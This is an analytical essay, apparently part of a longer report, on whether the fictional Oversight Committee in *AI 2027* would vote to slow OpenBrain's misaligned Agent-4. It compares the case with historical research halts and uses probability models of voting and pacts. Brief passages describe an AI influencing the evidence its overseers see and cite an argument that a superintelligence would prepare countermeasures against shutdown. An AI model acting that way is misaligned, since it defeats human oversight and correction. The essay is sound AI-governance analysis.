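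| Fission physicists, 1939 | A dozen or more people in four countries | Scientific credit, research money, fear of Germany | None over other laboratories | Unknown (Germany) | About three weeks | Printing of results, but no research | Under a month; a new version in 1940 lasted through the war |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Eight of nine members | Outside advisers with other jobs | None | Soviet Super thought uncertain within ten years | One weekend | A crash programme for the Super | About three months |
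| Truman and his special committee, 1949–50 | The President and three advisers | State Department, Defense Department, Atomic Energy Commission | Full, over the government | Unknown | Two meetings in six weeks | Nothing | – |
| Nixon and his National Security Council, 1969 | The President and his senior advisers | Secretary of Defense against the weapons, Joint Chiefs for them | Full, over the government | Unknown | Seven months | Biological weapons, then toxins | Since 1969, apart from a small CIA stock |
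| Berg's committee and Asilomar, 1974–75 | 11 signatories, then about 150 participants | Wanted to do the experiments themselves | None until funders adopted the rules | Other laboratories, often close | Three months for the letter, four days for the conference | Two types of experiment | Seven months, longer for some work |
| Leaders of an AI company, 2026 | A few executives | Sales, investors, safety | Full, over their own company | Usually a few months | Days, where known | Some training, some tests, one release | From 11 days to a planned six weeks or more |
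| Oversight Committee (fictional), 2027 | Ten votes | Company leaders and government officials | Full, over OpenBrain | Two months | A few weeks at most | Agent-4, but not the project | About three months |

The scenario's committee can give binding orders, as Truman, Nixon and the AI executives could, but it is unusual in deciding by vote, where six votes out of ten are enough. In 1939 any laboratory could end the halt alone, and Truman in 1950 and Nixon in 1969 each made the final decision himself.

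### Pacts that any member can break

Szilard's plan worked only if every laboratory kept quiet. If n groups make such a pact and each independently keeps to it with probability q, the pact holds with probability qⁿ. For ten groups that are each 90% reliable, this is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To make the pact 90% reliable, each group would have to be about 99% reliable.

By Weart's account, Szilard and his friends needed about eight laboratories to keep quiet. Silence from seven would have achieved little without the eighth, so if seven had been certain to keep quiet and Paris had a 30% chance of joining them, the pact would have had a 30% chance too. Weart's judgement that the campaign came within an inch of success therefore seems generous.

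Organisers also have to know whom to ask. A secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram about secret experiments in Paris, and Szilard guessed from it that Joliot was working on fission. The guess happened to be right, though Weart could not establish what the telegram was about. In 1940 the physicists did not know to ask McMillan and Abelson to withhold their letter on the route to plutonium.

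The formula can make pacts look weaker than they are, because groups do not always decide independently. War and the fall of France simultaneously made many physicists more willing to keep quiet. A serious AI accident might similarly make laboratories more willing to pause, even if they would not otherwise trust each other to do so.

The Oversight Committee can approve a slowdown without everyone's consent, because the four members who lose the vote still have to accept the result. This makes its slowdown more plausible than Szilard's embargo, at least inside OpenBrain.

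### The unilateralist's curse

A secrecy pact can fail even if nobody in it is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if they think the action would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them. The most optimistic person decides what happens, so harmful actions go ahead too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

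In their model the action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If V is negative, each person wrongly judges it positive with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x. The chance that none of N people acts is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the pact formula with q = 1 − p, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the action's harm equals one standard deviation, the usual measure of the errors' spread. One person deciding alone would wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

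Joliot's team had its own reasons to publish, so the model probably understates the danger to Szilard's pact. Bostrom and colleagues offer Joseph Rotblat as a possible example from the same year. Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium might cause an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody, then changed his mind when war broke out. They credit him with unilaterally starting the British bomb project. This overstates his role, since by Weart's account George Thomson had decided to warn the British government after reading the French paper that spring. But his case illustrates the problem well, because Rotblat's silence could not have kept Britain from finding out.

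One remedy is for each person to require a larger estimated benefit before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimate should exceed 0.54 standard deviations in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. Another remedy is to "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping one's own opinion but following the group's decision. Fermi did this in March 1939 when he agreed to hold back his paper because the majority wanted to.

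A majority vote among everyone able to act works well in the model because it follows the middle opinion instead of the most extreme one. If five people face the harmful action in the example above, it goes ahead 58% of the time when any of them can act alone, 16% when one person decides for all, and 3% when a majority must agree. By this reasoning, a committee should be better at stopping a dangerous project than five companies deciding separately.

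The Oversight Committee can remove the unilateralist's curse within OpenBrain but not between OpenBrain and DeepCent, because DeepCent has no vote and has not promised to respect the result. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that a country determined to press ahead should have a vote in such a case, since it would influence the others without giving anything up.

They also warn that a vote among those able to act may favour action, because people who thought the technology too dangerous never acquired the means to build it. The company's seats have this bias, since anyone who refused on principle to build such a system is unlikely to be running OpenBrain. The officials' seats only partly correct for it.

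Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle, because much recognised progress came from people who defied their peers. They mention Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failed defiance.

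The slowdown in *AI 2027* depends on an insider defying OpenBrain by leaking the misalignment memo. Any one insider could do this. If 200 people knew of the memo and each had a 99% chance of staying silent, there would be only a 13% chance of it remaining secret. The leak and the public pressure that follows are therefore among the more believable steps towards the vote.

### Six votes out of ten

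If members vote independently and each favours slowing down with probability p, the chance of at least six votes is the sum of C(10,k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 10, where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of ten. The table gives the chance of a slowdown under two rules.

| Chance that each member favours slowing | Slowing needs six votes | Continuing needs six votes |
|---|---|---|
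| 40% | 17% | 37% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 60% | 63% | 83% |

The rules give different results only when the committee ties, which happens a quarter of the time if each member is equally likely to vote either way. *AI 2027* has no rule for ties, but Agent-4 is already at work in October, so a tie would probably leave it running. If the contract required the committee to approve each new model, the same ten members would stop Agent-4 much more often. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alarms works this way on a small scale.

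Real committee members do not vote independently. They hear the same evidence, try to persuade each other and often answer to the same boss. Suppose the researchers' briefing is equally likely to go well or badly, and each member has an 80% chance of favouring a slowdown if it goes well and a 20% chance if it goes badly. Each member's overall chance is still 50%, but the motion passes 49% of the time, compared with 38% if they voted independently.

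A shared briefing also makes close results much rarer. A 6–4 vote either way happens 41% of the time when members decide independently and each has an even chance of voting either way, but only 9% of the time in the example with the shared briefing. The General Advisory Committee showed how strongly members can influence each other. If each of its eight members had decided separately, with an even chance of opposing the Super, the chance of all eight opposing it would have been 1 in 256. According to the questioning printed by Time, Oppenheimer had spoken of "a surprising unanimity", though Conant's influence over the weekend makes it less surprising.

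The fictional committee has two natural blocs, the company's leaders and the government's officials. *AI 2027* does not specify how the ten seats are split between them. Suppose each company member has a 30% chance of favouring a slowdown, each official has a 60% chance, and a slowdown needs six votes.

| Seats for company and government | Members vote separately | Each side votes as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
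| 6 and 4 | 19% | 30% |
| 5 and 5 | 25% | 18% |
| 4 and 6 | 32% | 60% |

A bloc with six seats decides alone. If the company and the government have five each, both must favour slowing, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Moving one seat from the company to the government gives the government six and raises the chance of slowing to 60%. Whoever negotiates the contract might therefore have more influence over the result than anyone who speaks in the debate.

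A 6–4 vote requires at least one member to break with their bloc of five. If one official sided with the company, it would win 6–4, and if one executive sided with the government instead, the officials would win by the same margin. The difference between the two endings of *AI 2027* could be as small as which bloc loses one vote.

### What happens to narrow majorities

The real vote closest to the one in the scenario is the Atomic Energy Commission's 3–2 vote against developing the hydrogen bomb in November 1949. By late January 1950, Lilienthal was the only one of the three commissioners in the majority still certain to oppose it. The 4–2 majority on OpenAI's board that removed Sam Altman in 2023 lasted less than five days.

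Other groups avoided a close vote. In its covering letter, the General Advisory Committee described the members' separate views as attached to the report but not part of it, so it could send the commission a conclusion that all eight supported, although they disagreed about what to promise. In 1950 Lilienthal went along with the special committee despite his doubts. In 1969 General Wheeler gave way once he saw that he was isolated.

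People seek consensus partly because those who lose a close vote can make trouble afterwards. The scenario accounts for this, since OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first to satisfy the losing side. But a real committee this divided would be more likely to postpone the question, adopt the CEO's compromise or ask the President to decide.

This makes the vote less plausible, but the majority only has to last until the investigation of Agent-4 produces better evidence. Opponents of the Super could not expect similar evidence to support them, because further work could show only whether the bomb was feasible.

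### Judging one's own project

Several members of the Oversight Committee run the project they are judging. They would lose money, status and perhaps control of the company by slowing down, so their presence makes a vote to slow down less likely.

Having OpenBrain's leaders on the committee also makes a slowdown easier to carry out. Melvin Laird's department owned the biological weapons he wanted to give up, Berg and his colleagues postponed their own experiments, and the executives of 2026 stopped their own companies' training runs. By contrast, the General Advisory Committee's members had other jobs, and the people who wanted to build the Super could work around them. OpenBrain's leaders know which systems use Agent-4 and can tell their staff to shut them down. If officials forced the decision on them, they could delay it or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

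The Oversight Committee is at a disadvantage because it is new. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the General Advisory Committee, gave it nine members and made it responsible for advising the commission on scientific and technical matters. By October 1949 that committee had been giving advice for nearly three years. The Oversight Committee's members have had only weeks to learn whose judgement to trust, and they depend on OpenBrain for almost everything they know about Agent-4.

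The government and the company could also rewrite the contract that created the committee. In the slowdown ending, the merger with five competitors brings in new leaders within about a month. The committee then has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, so the ten people who voted in October may no longer be a majority in November.

The enlarged committee also adopts a rule that the full committee must approve any change to OpenBrain's Spec, the document that sets out how its AI systems should behave. If that means every member must approve, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving a given change, a committee of ten would pass it 35% of the time and a committee of twenty 12%. The rule protects members from a faction that wants to give the AI secret instructions, but it could also block new safety restrictions.

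### Whether the President would decide

The atomic energy commissioners referred the decision on the hydrogen bomb to Truman in a 1949 memorandum, printed by the State Department. They wrote, "We recognize fully that this decision is one for the President." Truman agreed, and in his announcement, published by the Truman Library, he presented the decision as part of his responsibility as Commander in Chief.

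A President facing the outcry over Agent-4 would have at least as much reason to take over. The scenario does not name him as a committee member until November, but the officials on the committee work for him. They would probably ask him for instructions before the October vote and then vote as a bloc.

The scenario's later chapters also suggest that the President would make the slowdown decision himself. He makes the final decision on China's treaty offer in one ending and on merging the American companies in the other, so it would be odd for him to leave the most important choice to ten other people.

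A President who decides alone and is 40% likely to favour slowing down will do so 40% of the time, compared with 17% for a committee of ten independent members who are each 40% likely to favour it. At 60% the difference almost disappears, since the committee slows down 63% of the time. Giving the President the decision therefore helps the slowdown most when typical opinion is against it, because one unusual person can overrule the rest, as Nixon overruled the Joint Chiefs.

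A President's views may also differ from the committee's, because he is further from the technical evidence and closer to the politics of rivalry with China. Both Truman and Nixon made the choice that their Secretary of Defense preferred, so the officials who brief the President could matter more than the ten people on the committee. The slowdown ending would be more believable if one of those officials had already wanted to stop before the leak, as Laird wanted to end the biological weapons programme before the National Security Council took it up.

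### What the committee has to give up

The slowdown in *AI 2027* is more limited than its name suggests, because OpenBrain changes its model and how it builds models but continues the project. This is closer to the partial pauses of 2026 than to a renunciation such as Nixon's.

This makes the vote more plausible, because a member who wants to beat China can support a slowdown without giving up that aim. The General Advisory Committee also offered an alternative, but its alternative relied on atomic bombs that already existed, whereas OpenBrain has to build its replacement while DeepCent catches up.

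How much a slowdown hurts a developer's competitive position depends on how long it lasts compared with the developer's lead. With a competitor three months behind, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half its lead, and OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 would have used up about an eighth. OpenBrain has a lead of only two months and takes three to get back to the level of Agent-4, which is one and a half times its lead.

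The committee is therefore asking for a familiar kind of pause, but one that requires a much larger sacrifice than any AI company is known to have made. Its members might still agree to begin, because investigating Agent-4 would take only part of the two months, and they would have better evidence before rebuilding used up the rest.

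## How much a handful of cases can prove

Two of the four historical attempts at a halt failed and two succeeded. Joliot's team published in 1939 and Truman rejected the General Advisory Committee's advice in 1950, but Nixon closed the biological weapons programme and the biologists of 1974 kept to their moratorium. It is tempting to conclude that a group like the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has about an even chance of slowing down. Anyone who reasons this way relies on three claims:

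1. The past cases resemble the committee's choice in the respects that decide whether people stop.
2. Nobody picked the cases because of how they ended.
3. Their results should therefore change our estimate of how likely such a committee is to stop.

### Which decisions people remember

Decisions usually become famous when people fight over them and leave documents behind. The debate over the Super meets both conditions, partly because the government later used the committee's report against Oppenheimer. If Truman had taken the committee's advice and nobody had ever found a working design, the episode would probably interest only specialists.

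The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control but mostly forget weapons that nobody built. Few people know, for example, that Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Suppose 100 groups consider stopping a technology and 50 of them do. If historians hear about 10% of the groups that stop and 40% of those that don't, they will know of five that stopped and 20 that didn't. Stopping will seem to happen 20% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

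People can also misread why a project stopped. Maas writes that when a government drops a promising weapon, later observers often assume the weapon was never viable and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. He thinks this makes people too pessimistic about restraint.

The opposite mistake is to count a case as restraint when people stopped only because they no longer feared that a rival would use the weapon. Maas lists radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, among those that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned. Ord describes an early part of this history. By mid-1943 some leading American atomic scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food supplies, so they worked out which radioactive materials would be easiest to make and most harmful. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany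 was unlikely to try it.

Successful halts also attract attention, especially from people who want more of them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against leaving AI unregulated, cites Asilomar as evidence that risky research can continue under careful controls. People remember some of the four historical cases as warnings and others as models, so it is hard to tell which way the set is biased.

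Better records of quiet stops would not solve the problem by themselves. They would add many more cases, but many of those would have nothing to do with caution. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon ordinary AI projects, using published literature, a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. They found that earlier research had concentrated on systems already in use, so projects that ended before release were much less visible. Ethical concerns were only one of the six kinds of reason they found for abandoning projects. Others included poor data, lack of money and loss of interest from management.

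How people remember past technologies may affect what they attempt next. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often described its development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same idea to argue that pausing AI was not feasible. If legislators believe nobody ever stops a technology, they are less likely to try to stop one, and their inaction then seems to confirm the belief.

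### Lists of technologies that people left alone

Some researchers have searched for the forgotten cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, contains three cases that the group had investigated.

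| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
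| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | People blame ethics boards for harm but not for delay |

The list also has eleven plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans. Three more entries are other occasions when people passed up an apparent advantage, such as the slow start of nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War.

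*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives ten examples, some of them broad categories. Grace looked for technologies that safety or ethical concerns had drastically slowed and that she guessed had substantial economic value. One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Another is human cloning, which hardly anyone pursues, although countries never explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

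Maas considers a wider range of cases. He gives six kinds of reason why technologies arrived late and ten examples, or groups of examples, of technologies that people deliberately dropped. In one case of delay, mechanised sawmills went unused in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The abandoned projects include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered.

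A common objection is that many of these technologies were unprofitable or little wanted. Grace partly concedes this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, writing that "maybe these just aren't useful". It is also hard to see what a government would have done with Teller's 10-gigaton bomb. Like Nixon's decision, such cases are weaker evidence that a few people can halt a technology that is in demand.

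The objection is weaker for the three cases that AI Impacts investigated, but it still applies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt these cases is uncertainty about who could have captured the value. A vaccine that arrived a month or two earlier would have saved lives, but its manufacturer might not have earned much more. The temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. OpenBrain, by contrast, would keep far more of the value of its AI.

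These lists are also poor evidence of how often people stop. AI Impacts was looking for cases of restraint, and found them by brainstorming, asking others and reading. Nobody has made a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop. The lists are good evidence against the claim Grace wanted to rebut, that people always build whatever is profitable.

Most of the examples did not depend on a few people deciding together either. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an online essay, uses American nuclear power to argue that heavy regulation can stop progress in one industry while the rest of society moves on. Stopping nuclear progress took many regulators, protesters and politicians several decades, whereas the Oversight Committee has a few weeks.

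Geoengineering research comes closer to a decision by a few people. A small community of climate scientists held the subject back by treating it as taboo until a prominent member, the editor of a major journal, broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts also found that regulators stop valuable technologies partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit when an approval turns out well. Truman's advisers had more reason to fear blame for holding back.

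### What counts as a case

A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the estimate depends on which cases one includes. If a group stopped in k out of n cases, the rule puts the chance of a stop next time at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every chance of stopping from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts for the results. This is the same as adding one imaginary stop and one imaginary failure to the record, so two failures in a row do not imply that stopping is impossible.

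| Cases counted | Stops | Estimated chance | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 0 | 50% | 5–95% |
| All four historical cases | 2 of 4 | 50% | 19–81% |
| All four, with fission secrecy as a success because it held from 1940 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 34–92% |
| Only 1939 and 1949 | 0 of 2 | 25% | 2–63% |
| Only 1949 | 0 of 1 | 33% | 3–78% |

These figures illustrate uncertainty and are not a forecast of what any committee will do. The four historical cases narrow the range but leave the estimate at 50%, which is what the rule gives without any cases.

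The estimate counts only 1939 and 1949 because they involved a feared rival and a technology that some people thought decisive. Neither case fits perfectly, because the General Advisory Committee did not think the Super decisive and Szilard never asked anyone to stop research. Leaving out 1939 for that reason would remove a failure and raise the estimate from 25% to 33%, but the smaller sample would also widen the range.

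A larger set of cases gives a very different answer. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so if there were 31 to 38 programmes, between 22 and 29 of them did not lead to a lasting arsenal. Laplace's rule then gives a 70–75% chance that a programme stops. But a country that can rely on an ally's nuclear weapons loses much less by giving up its own programme, and some of the programmes counted here never got beyond discussion.

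The AI pauses of 2026 would also raise the estimate. Adding four of them (OpenAI's pauses in August and September, and Anthropic's training pause in August and its later six-week delay) to the four historical cases gives six stops out of eight and an estimate of 70%. This estimate is misleading because companies have little reason to announce that they considered stopping and decided against it, so most of those decisions are missing from the count.

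Laplace's rule also assumes that every case has the same chance of a stop and that no case affects another. There is no obvious reason why that chance should be the same for hydrogen bombs and gene splicing. The cases also overlap, since Fermi took part in those of 1939 and 1949, and DuBridge in those of 1949 and 1969.

With so few cases, a person's starting belief matters more than the record. Someone might start out thinking that groups stop only 10% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen one stop in ten cases. The two failures alone would lower that estimate to 8%, while all four historical cases together would raise it to 21%. Either way, they would still think a stop unlikely, whereas someone who started at 50% could reasonably think it about as likely as not.

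### How far AI resembles the earlier technologies

Ord considers the atomic bomb one of the most informative examples for thinking about AI, but he warns against relying too heavily on one case. He compares its history to another traveller's account of a journey "in a nearby land", which can reveal dangers but is not a map. He also notes that his list of people who influenced the bomb over-represents those whose actions were easy to observe and had large effects. The list is therefore a poor guide to how much a determined person should expect to achieve.

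*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides terms for describing rivalry, cautionary examples of failed policies, and a reminder that governments once seriously discussed radical proposals such as international control of atomic energy. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not justify using it to estimate a probability, because that requires the cases to be similar.

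*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges a similar trade-off. It focuses on nuclear precedents partly because AI researchers already know them, and it prioritizes clarity over a precise analogy.

Several differences, including the chance to profit during development, make a halt in AI less likely than the historical record suggests. Maas thinks countries and companies found it easier to give up technologies that needed many years of work and offered nothing profitable along the way. Unlike the developers of the hydrogen bomb, who had no intermediate product to sell, AI companies can sell each new model while they build the next.

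AI also spreads quickly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the harm AI could do with that of nuclear technology, but points out that building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas people can copy a released AI model cheaply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training would take less than half of one percent of the original amount after five years. A halt that depends on watching a few large data centres would become harder to enforce every year.

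No past technology could influence the decision to stop it, either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would anticipate attempts to shut it down and prepare countermeasures. Agent-4 is not yet that capable when the committee votes, but its successor controls the evidence that members see. In 1949, the opponents of the Super lost little in this respect by waiting for more evidence, because the bomb could not influence the debate.

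Other differences favour a halt, and the most important is that an AI system might destroy the people who build it. Grace uses a simple two-player game to show how this risk changes a race. A player who builds loses one point, and a player who builds alone also takes ten points from the other. If a catastrophe follows, both players lose ten points. The table gives one player's expected result, using her invented numbers.

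| One player's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build, with no chance of catastrophe | +9 | −1 |
| Build, with a 50% chance of catastrophe | −1 | −6 |
| Build, with certain catastrophe | −11 | −11 |

With these numbers, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, copy the rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is higher. In the middle range, both players could safely hold back if each expected the other to.

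*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a more elaborate model, finding that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's own interests, although the conditions for one currently look limited. It also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2022 Maas thought public aversion to AI was weak or absent, so this difference may have narrowed.

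The largest AI projects are also easier to find than a few theorists with calculating machines, because they need huge data centres that only a few companies can afford. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if this remains true. But it warns that a data centre training a dangerous AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power station is recognisable early in its construction.

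AI incidents can provide evidence before the worst happens. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and of deliberate infection still cite old disasters decades later, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed its own incidents. Nobody had built the Super, so its opponents had no accident to cite. But even if incidents led to AI regulation as strict as that for nuclear power, it could fail by missing one project. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

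Ord describes a lesser-known episode from 1942 that in one respect resembles the committee's problem more closely than the famous cases do. A small group, working in secret and afraid of a rival, had to consider whether its own project might kill everyone. While American physicists were discussing a hydrogen bomb, Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or sea that would burn the whole world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

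The physicists did new calculations, decided the reaction was impossible, and went on with the project. They were right, but secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their work, and they had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. Twelve years later, scientists at Los Alamos expected about 5 megatons from the Bravo test and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord suggests that the 1942 group should have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to check the danger independently. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the outside researchers who investigate Agent-4 arrive only after the committee has voted.
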